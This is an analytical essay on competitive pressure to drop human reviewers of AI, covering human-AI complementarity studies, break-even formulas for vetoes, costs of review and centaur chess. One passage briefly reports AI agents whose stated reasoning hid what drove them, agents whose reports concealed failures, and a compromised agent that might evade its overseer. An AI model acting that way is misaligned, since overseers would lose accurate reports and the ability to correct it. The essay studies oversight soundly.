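# Competitive pressure to remove human reviewers from AI systems

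## What human review of an AI system is for

Human review of an AI system means that a person examines the system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a hospital might use software to read each chest X-ray and list likely diseases. A radiologist then looks at the same image. If the radiologist disagrees with the software, the radiologist's reading goes into the patient's report instead of the software's. This power to stop or replace what the AI proposes is called a veto.

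The usual argument for giving a radiologist a veto is that the radiologist can correct the software's mistakes and may know things about the patient that the image does not show. But the software alone may read images more accurately than the radiologist who checks it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than 78 percent of them, and the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average. A hospital whose software is more accurate than its radiologists pays for a check that may well make its readings worse. A rival that lets the software report alone saves the radiologist's fee, answers sooner and perhaps makes fewer mistakes. These advantages create competitive pressure to remove human reviewers. How much the hospital would lose by removing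 the radiologist depends on why it wanted one.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The radiologist who signs every report is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The safety driver of an Uber test car was on the loop in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The driver was watching a television show on a phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian, as EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recounts. (EDPS is the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data.)

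*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields that give the human different roles. In aviation, the operator has to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, a person authorises the consequential act, and in machine learning, people's corrections become training data. Someone using an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, now has all of these roles at once while also trying to get work done.

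Lawyers often use the phrase more loosely. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes some people who are on the loop in the sense above. They deliberately don't require the person to be any good at the job, because many laws put people into automated processes without making sure they can do anything useful there.

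Having a person approve every decision gives the tightest control but is the slowest arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers start rubber-stamping when volume is high, and that on-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance that fades. Some agents do ask their users for permission as they go, so the survey goes too far in calling approval of each action impossible by construction once an agent plans and acts across a long task. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people using such agents approve prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention.

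### Human alone, AI alone, both together

To find out whether a reviewer improves accuracy, a researcher has to measure three things on the same task: how well the human does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Many experiments leave out the AI alone. Such an experiment can show augmentation, which means that human plus AI does better than the human alone. It cannot show complementarity, which means that human plus AI does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the comparison in terms of losses, where a loss is a measure of error on a given set of cases. Complementarity holds if

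L(team) < L(human) and L(team) < L(AI).

It is a yes-or-no property, so a team that scores far above the human but slightly below the AI does not have it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows the difference clearly. People worked with an AI on separate tasks that used the same interface and the same pool of participants. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both of the tasks below.

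| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | yes | no |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | yes | yes |

In the hotel task, people with help from the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. The first comparison, which measures augmentation, is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to buy AI software for its radiologists. The hospital needs the second comparison if it already has the software and is deciding whether to keep the radiologists.

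On average, a human and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, and in more than 95 percent of the systems the human made the final decision. The team beat the human alone by 0.64 on a standardised scale, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation of performance, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two alone. The team beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

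Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier pool. On average, the human and AI together outperformed the human alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so over nine-tenths of this literature could show only whether adding AI improved on the human alone. Those 171 may also come from unusual experiments, and results vary so much between tasks that neither average predicts what would happen in a particular hospital. Still, two nearly separate bodies of work found the same pattern, so anyone who claims that a human and an AI together will beat the AI alone in a particular case needs evidence from that case.

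### What an accuracy score leaves out

Organisations and legislators want human reviewers for reasons besides reducing errors on average. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may fill in an automated decision and point out that some are not meant to make the system more accurate. For AI systems, five purposes matter most: reducing errors on average, preventing rare severe harm, detecting misuse or an AI that pursues the wrong goals, making a person answerable for the result, and letting the affected person contest the decision.

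One purpose of human review is to correct errors, as the case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages, all with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was 44 percent, which is still very high but less than half the rate without review. Accuracy is the right measure for this purpose, because it only requires counting wrong decisions with and without the reviewer.

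Plain accuracy is a poorer measure when some errors are much worse than others. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should act on a suspected disease when the odds that it is present exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio is 1/9, and the radiologist should act at any probability above 10 percent. A radiologist who follows this rule will raise many false alarms and be less accurate than a colleague who acts only above 50 percent, but their patients will be better off.

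A reviewer who prevents a rare disaster can be worth having even if they lower a system's accuracy. An agent might propose a million actions, one of which would permanently erase a company's records. A reviewer who stops that action but wrongly blocks a hundred harmless ones lowers accuracy by 99 cases in a million. Most companies would accept that trade. American policy on nuclear weapons rests on a similar judgment. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that the White House forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Nobody could derive that rule from an error rate, because there is no set of nuclear launches on which to test a system.

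Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They treat complementarity as the most demanding way to succeed. A person can also reduce harm by taking over when the system fails or by catching some of its errors. By that standard, a reviewer who fails the previous section's test might still be worth having, though someone would have to show that the harm the reviewer prevents outweighs the errors the reviewer adds.

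An accuracy score also misses misuse, because it compares the AI's outputs with the correct answers to the task it was set, even if a fraudster set that task. An AI that pursues the wrong goals may do ordinary work correctly for months, so its record on that work is weak evidence about the one action that matters. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a paper led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) therefore want overseers to look for unsafe states and malfunctions as well as inaccurate outputs. Reviewers may not notice these problems, however. Mitchell and colleagues cite agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and agents whose reports concealed failures. A reviewer who reads only the report will miss both. Ditz and colleagues add that an attacker can bribe or threaten the person with the veto, and that a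 capable enough AI agent that has come under attack might try to evade that person.

Responsibility and contestation concern the people around a decision more than its correctness. A physician who has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly answer for it. If the physician lacks these but still has to sign, the accuracy score is the same, but the physician becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events they could not influence. Crootof and colleagues observe that this also shields the people who designed, bought and deployed the system.

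A prisoner who is refused parole needs to know why in order to decide whether to accept the refusal or challenge it. If an algorithm correctly refuses parole but gives no reasons, the refusal is scored as a success, but the prisoner has nothing to argue against. EDPS calls for explanations good enough for people to understand and challenge the decisions that affect them. A human reviewer can help provide these explanations, although an appeal after the decision might work just as well. A reviewer who invents a justification for an output they do not understand makes matters worse.

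These further purposes do not justify every reviewer. Some people are in the loop to preserve their jobs, a role Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body". They note that protecting doctors' jobs achieves little if those doctors injure more patients. A hospital that defends a reviewer's veto on grounds other than accuracy should be able to name those grounds and explain how the reviewer serves them.

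### Two costs and three outcomes

Review can cost accuracy, and it costs time or money. Accuracy falls when the reviewer wrongly changes more correct outputs than they repair wrong ones, or when the changes do more harm than the repairs do good. Time and money go on wages and on waiting. Agarwal and colleagues put the two costs into one expression. For each case, a hospital can let the AI decide, let a radiologist decide, or let a radiologist decide with the AI's prediction in view, and it should choose the option that makes

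m × V + C

as small as possible. V is the expected loss from wrong decisions, counted in missed diagnoses. The factor m is the price in dollars of one missed diagnosis, and C is the cost of the radiologist's time. The AI's prediction is free in this model. C is the same with the AI's help as without it, because the radiologists in the experiment took about as long either way.

C, the cost of the review itself, needs to be counted separately because it remains even when the reviewer never makes a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues paid the companies that supplied radiologists $7.50 to $13 per reading. Suppose that a reading costs $10 and that a flawless radiologist finds one AI error in every thousand X-rays. Each corrected error then costs $10,000. That is cheap for a missed cancer but absurd for a minor finding that the treating doctor would have ignored, and a hospital under pressure to save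 money will notice the expense.

The expression treats delay as something to minimise, but delay is sometimes the purpose of the review. Crootof and colleagues give the example of high-frequency trading, where a rule requiring a human to approve each trade would be intended to slow the machines down. The expression also leaves out the value of having a person who answers for the result and of a patient being able to contest it. A manager who minimises the expression will drop the reviewer whatever those are worth, unless a court, a regulator or a customer puts a price on them.

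An organisation that no longer wants to pay these costs can end up with one of three arrangements, which public argument often confuses. One is removal, where nobody reviews the decision any more. Removal can be undone. MIDAS made fraud findings without human review until Michigan agreed, after a class action, to involve a person in every one.

Another is nominal review, in which the reviewer approves nearly everything unread. Staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income. According to EDPS, many of them passed notices on without proper review because management set volume targets. In Poland, advisors at public employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had too many cases and too little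 training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. EDPS does not attribute either failure to an algorithm that was better than the staff. Workload and targets were enough to undermine review, which suggests that this can happen long before an AI is reliable enough to trust. Nominal review is cheap and doesn't reduce accuracy, since the reviewer changes nothing. It also keeps a person available to blame and lets the public go on believing that somebody is checking.

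The remaining possibility is to relocate control, so that people no longer make each decision but instead set the goals or limits, or decide whether the system runs at all. Crootof and colleagues use the elevator to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Now that elevator operators are gone, no human is in the loop if the task is only to move the car up and down, but if it includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and always was. For AI, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Gaube and colleagues describe a designer who watches for declining performance across many cases and retrains the system. One person can oversee far more decisions this way, but harm to an individual comes to light late. For example, a month-end review of error rates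 does little to help a patient whose X-ray the software misread weeks earlier.

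## How a human veto can lower accuracy

On a yes-or-no question, each veto either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right answer wrong. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the people working with the AI introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected, so they did worse than the AI alone.

### The break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the remaining errors are the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − c), plus the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f:

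error after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review helps if this is smaller than e, which means that e × c has to exceed (1 − e) × f. Solving for e gives the break-even point:

e > f / (c + f).

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct outputs. The break-even error rate is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7 percent. The table shows what this reviewer does to 1,000 cases as the AI improves.

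| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors repaired | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 (7.7%) |
| 5.7% | 57 | 28 | 28 | 57 (5.7%) |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 32 (3.2%) |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. When the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, the reviewer removes almost a quarter of the errors. When the AI errs in only 2 percent of cases, the same reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. With a perfect AI, the reviewer would introduce errors in 3 percent of cases. In practice, reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare, which raises the AI error rate at which review stops improving accuracy.

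An organisation that later learns the right answers can run this test on its own records without estimating c or f. On yes-or-no questions, a veto improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 65 percent of the overrides are right when the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, but only about 25 percent are right when it errs in 2 percent. Most overrides are wrong in the second case, even though the reviewer is almost 17 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one.

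A reviewer could respond to a better AI by overriding it less often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes checking with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell errors from correct work (sensitivity) from how suspicious something must look before the person acts (the criterion). In that theory c is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and sensitivity is

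d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 1.9. With the AI at 2 percent errors, the best criterion for someone of that sensitivity is to change only about 0.13 percent of correct outputs, which means catching only 13 percent of the errors. The error rate then falls from 2 percent to 1.87 percent. So a veto need not lower accuracy if the reviewer hardly ever uses it, but the gain is then about one error for every 760 cases reviewed.

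### Catch rates and override rates of real reviewers

The formula requires measured values of c and f, which few experiments report directly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing so. It combines ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people kept their wrong answer in 66 percent of those cases. In another 13 percent of all cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their right answer in 80 percent of those cases.

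Assuming people never changed an answer on which they and the AI already agreed, they corrected about 10 of the AI's wrong answers per hundred cases and replaced about 14 right answers with wrong ones. The catch rate was therefore 45 percent, the false override rate 18 percent and the break-even point about 28 percent. The AI's error rate was 23 percent, below the break-even point, so leaving the final decision to people raised the error rate to roughly 26 percent. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different tasks, and in some of the data sets people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI.

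Berger and colleagues also simulated having a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. By the same arithmetic, this brings the error rate back to about the AI's own 23 percent. The second person is needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task.

Experts do not necessarily have lower break-even points. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. If every disagreement had overruled the AI, review would have improved accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 19 percent of the time. But the experts often didn't act on their doubts. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so a catch rate that counts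 only the errors reviewers notice can overstate how many they correct.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and could overrule it. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's 2024 summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look better by detaining more people. On average, misconduct before trial was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm.

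Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that most made overrides no better than random. When overrides are random, c equals f and the break-even point is 50 percent, so the reviewer helps only if the AI is wrong more often than it is right. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on facts that the algorithm ignored, such as drug use and the ability to pay bail. The worse judges released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case about a defendant arrested for a violent felony while on release. The veto therefore raised accuracy in some courtrooms and lowered it in others, so a court that could tell which judges were better would have no reason to treat all vetoes the same way.

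In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they could evidently recognise some errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is therefore too sweeping when it concludes from earlier research that people's judgments about when to depart from an algorithm are typically incorrect. Whether the screeners' overrides reduced errors overall also depends on how often the score was wrong. The finding is thus a stronger argument for keeping screeners beside an unreliable tool than beside one that almost never fails.

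### When some errors cost more than others

To weigh errors by the harm they do, let H be the harm done by an AI error that nobody corrects, h the harm done by a wrong override, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review then pays when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × h + k.

For the reviewer in the example and an AI with 2 percent errors, this becomes 0.01 × H > 0.0294 × h + k. If review is free, H has to be more than about three times h. That condition is easily met in medicine, where a missed disease is often many times worse than a false alarm. But the reviewer has to read 100 cases to correct one error, so each dollar spent reviewing a case raises the required H by $100. If a wrong override costs $100 and a review costs $10, an uncorrected error has to cost more than $1,294. If the AI errs only once in a thousand cases, H has to be about 60 times h even when review is free.

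Making reviewers more suspicious does not always catch enough extra errors to justify the added false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an example with AI models as the overseers. Giving them a detailed record of how a piece of work was produced cut the share of flawed items they missed from 1.4 percent to zero, but raised the share of sound items they wrongly flagged from 39 to 60 percent. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, the change is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. If just 2 percent of the items were flawed, a missed error would have to do more than 700 times as much harm.

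Checking can stop being worthwhile even if the reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find a defect in an AI's draft and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed defect takes 600 minutes to deal with later. Checking saves time only if the error rate exceeds 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for entries that an AI has read from a financial document. Reviewing an entry is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the chance that it will still be wrong after review, plus the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. Because that loss varies between entries, a bank that uses a single cut-off for all of them will check some trivial entries needlessly and let some costly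 errors through.

These rules depend on an accurate estimate of H, which is hard to make when the worst errors are rare. A reviewer who checks n outputs and finds no serious error can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 clean drafts to show that an error rate is below 0.85 percent. By the same rule, it takes about 300,000 clean cases to show that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000.

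H is also hard to estimate because it is an average, and a few disasters can make up almost all of it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an AI's errors costs $100 million and the rest cost $100 each. The true average is about $10,100. A company that examines 1,000 past errors has about a 90 percent chance of finding no disaster, and it would then estimate H at $100, about a hundredth of the true figure. When a reviewer prevents a disaster, the company has no recorded loss to correct its estimate with. If the reviewer blocks an action that would have deleted a customer database, the company can only guess what the deletion would have cost, or whether a backup would have restored the data.

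### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis is the broadest test of whether people who make the final decision improve on the AI. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the human-AI team's average score minus the average score of whatever the team is compared with, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between participants) and corrected for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table compares the team with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone.

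| Experimental results | Number | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall loss is small but probably not a fluke. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out any single result, experiment or paper, the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19.

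In the third of results where the human alone did better than the AI alone, that average compares the team with the human. It therefore doesn't show that adding a person to an AI usually makes the AI's results worse. Across all 370 results, the teams were 0.30 better than the AI alone, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, which is no clear difference. The evidence that a human veto lowers accuracy comes from the 249 results in which the AI alone did better than the human alone. As AI improves, more tasks will fall into that group.

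The formula predicts this kind of split, since a more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to fix. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. He suggests that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In the formula's terms, that person has a higher c or a lower f. Both explanations may well be true, and averages over whole experiments can't separate them. The difference matters because training could help a reviewer who misjudges the AI, but it can do little for a good reviewer whose AI makes almost no errors.

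The veto formula applies most directly to decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options or gave a number. The person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person usually chose the final one. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, a person can keep the good parts of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people add inspiration or knowledge while the AI handles the routine parts. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks alone is not, because there were only 34 results.

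### How far the result carries

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used tasks and software that the researchers had built for the purpose. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, supplied 164 of the 370 results. The results vary widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation. By year of publication, the average rose from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues see as a possible sign of progress in designing human-AI teams. But the team's score relative to the AI alone also rose over those years, from −0.21 to 0.67, which could simply mean that the later experiments gave people weaker AIs.

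People in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. The average g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were further apart, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

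This is a fair objection to using the 2024 average as a forecast for experienced professionals, who see many more than 30 cases. But it relies on a comparison between different experiments, none of which varied only the feedback. Many professionals also get slow or patchy feedback. A radiologist may never hear what became of a patient, and a bail judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

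The loss that *AutoAnalysis* found for generative AI also looks fairly reliable, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. When Vaccaro and colleagues excluded 8 outlying experiments out of 54, the average shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some mistakes probably remain. Teams did better where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea that much of the loss comes from one party having to overrule the other.

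None of these averages captures rare disasters. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee raised this problem with the first version of the 2024 paper. The referee argued that people insist on human supervision in high-stakes work because they worry about unusual cases, and that error rates of 1 percent or even 0.1 percent can cripple a software system. An error that occurs once in a thousand cases has a 3 percent chance of appearing in a session of 30. The editor asked the researchers to respond, and they added a passage granting the point and proposing that future experiments weight errors by their severity.

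## Chess: how human partners stopped adding strength

Chess players who teamed up with computers had years of practice and learned the result of every game, whereas most people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had one short session with an unfamiliar AI. These chess teams, called centaurs, paired a human with a chess program (an engine). The human made the final choice and so could veto any move. Centaurs often played against engines that had no human partner, so their results give some idea of how much the human added. From 2005 to 2008 the centaurs usually came out ahead, although engines were already stronger than any human. By 2017 their lead had almost disappeared.

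### The freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov proposed this kind of chess after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world champion. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each using a chess program on a PC. Kasparov had won their ordinary match 4–0 a month earlier, but this one ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

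In 2005 Playchess, a site run by the German company ChessBase, held the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, which anyone could enter with any help they liked. Two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, and one was an engine playing alone, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005).

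Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, roughly 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. In the final they beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong human colleague, 2.5 to 1.5. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

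A four-game final is weak evidence for such a general rule, but later tournaments gave the rule some support. Several grandmasters entered the sixth event in 2007, but none got through the preliminary. ChessBase reported that Cramton qualified for another final in 2008. Equipment and knowledge of engines also mattered a great deal. The team that won the second event relied on Hydra. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, led the winners of the third and sixth events.

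Engines playing alone did better in these tournaments than *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) suggests when it says that a centaur consistently took the highest rank. In the preliminary of the sixth event, about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play automatically. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that a copy of Rybka running alone on 32 processors came first and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines without human help. The same machine came only sixth in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Its opponents there knew they would face it and had three weeks to prepare.

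### What the human partners did

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones in two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. They also prepared their openings at length. In the third game of the final, which they won, they played a pawn move that Stephen had found in an old correspondence game, and Dobrov was soon in trouble. Seven moves later they rejected the pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and moved their queen instead, because this would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns.

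Much of this work consisted of steering the engines' search rather than approving or rejecting finished answers. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game between two centaurs in which Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check. Several engines rated the position as a draw, and he trusted them and exchanged pieces instead. In a later test, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to put the winning move first. When someone entered the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the key to the win in about half a minute. A human who suspected that the check was strong could therefore have got the right answer from the engine almost at once.

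Nickel points out that human partners also lose time on the clock and sometimes misread an engine's output or enter the wrong move. An engine playing alone keeps calculating without interruption while its opponent thinks.

### How large the advantage was

The most careful comparison of the quality of play is *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan (2013). Regan used Stockfish 4, a much newer engine, to evaluate the moves in 850 freestyle performances from the eight tournaments and 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. If the two groups were equally good, about half of the best performances on any measure should be freestyle.

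Freestyle players clearly led on one measure, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. They had 8 of the 10 best performances, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. The other two measures were based on how much each move worsened the player's position in Stockfish's estimate, either in raw terms or scaled to how lopsided the position already was. On both, freestyle players had slightly less than an even share of the best performances.

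The error measures are probably closer to playing strength than the match rate is, because a player who chooses the second of two equally good moves loses nothing but still counts as failing to match. But many of the best engine performances came from test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had only 60 or 90 minutes for a whole game plus some seconds per move. So Regan's figures are compatible with a real centaur advantage at equal time, but they don't demonstrate one.

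Centaurs still had a small lead over engines in the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants each played 29 games online. Anson Williams of England and his helpers won as "Intagrand" with 20.5 points, one more than the runner-up (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Entrants could play each round as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

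That lead is weaker evidence of the centaurs' strength than it appears. They played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and scored 65 percent with White but less than 45 percent with Black. If they had played each color equally often, they would have scored about 54 percent. Even if the two sides had been equally strong, a split of wins as uneven as 24 to 13 would have occurred about one time in ten. The centaurs only broke even, with four wins each and 22 draws, against a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on powerful hardware. Nickel himself concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

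In July 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether a strong human could make up for a weaker engine. He played four games against Stockfish 5 with the help of Rybka 3, which was six years old, and lost three and drew one (Naroditsky, 2014, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*). He put Rybka's rating at about 3050 and Stockfish's at 3290. With that 240-point deficit, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 20 percent, or 0.8 points in four games, and the team scored 0.5. Four games are too few to show whether Naroditsky helped or hurt Rybka, and the match is weak evidence of how a grandmaster would do when paired with the best engine.

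His notes on the games do show how a veto can work in both directions:

| Game | What Naroditsky did with Rybka's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Followed its top suggestion without checking and lost a pawn | Loss |
| 2 | Rightly rejected one suggestion, then hastily played a move it had only briefly preferred | Loss |
| 3 | Refused the knight capture it correctly recommended | Loss |
| 4 | Chose his favourite opening against its advice and blocked the position | Draw |

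By 2017 centaurs and engines were nearly level. Both played that year in a tournament on the InfinityChess server with $20,000 in prizes. Ozymandias (2017), a participant, corrected the results for disconnections and obvious slips in the article *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. In the corrected results, two engines led after 20 rounds with 11.5 points each, and the best three centaurs had 11. About 89 percent of games were draws, compared with about 67 percent in the 2014 event and about half in most of the early freestyle tournaments.

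Players disagreed about whether the human still helped. Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, thought a centaur was still better than an engine but the difference had become too small to matter. Jef Kaan, in the same discussion, said he could still use his intuition to choose an attacking move from several that the engines suggested. Thomas Zipproth, who built an opening book for engines, warned that mouse slips and lost connections would dominate the results unless players avoided them. A mouse slip spoils a correct move just as a wrong override does, and by 2017 engines made few errors that a human could correct to offset the loss.

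### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess gives the human partner the best chance to help, because players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, so players in its championships can all consult the same strong programs. In 2013 some players believed that the human no longer added anything in a 90-minute game but still helped when given a day per move.

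The correspondence chess federation's 33rd world championship final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 126 of its 136 games were drawn. The other ten counted as wins only because one player, the former champion A.S. Dronov, had died. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. The federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the next final, which started with 15, and Tani doubted that it would find 17 for the one after that. But entries to the federation's norm tournaments, where players earn titles, rose by about 6 percent in 2024.

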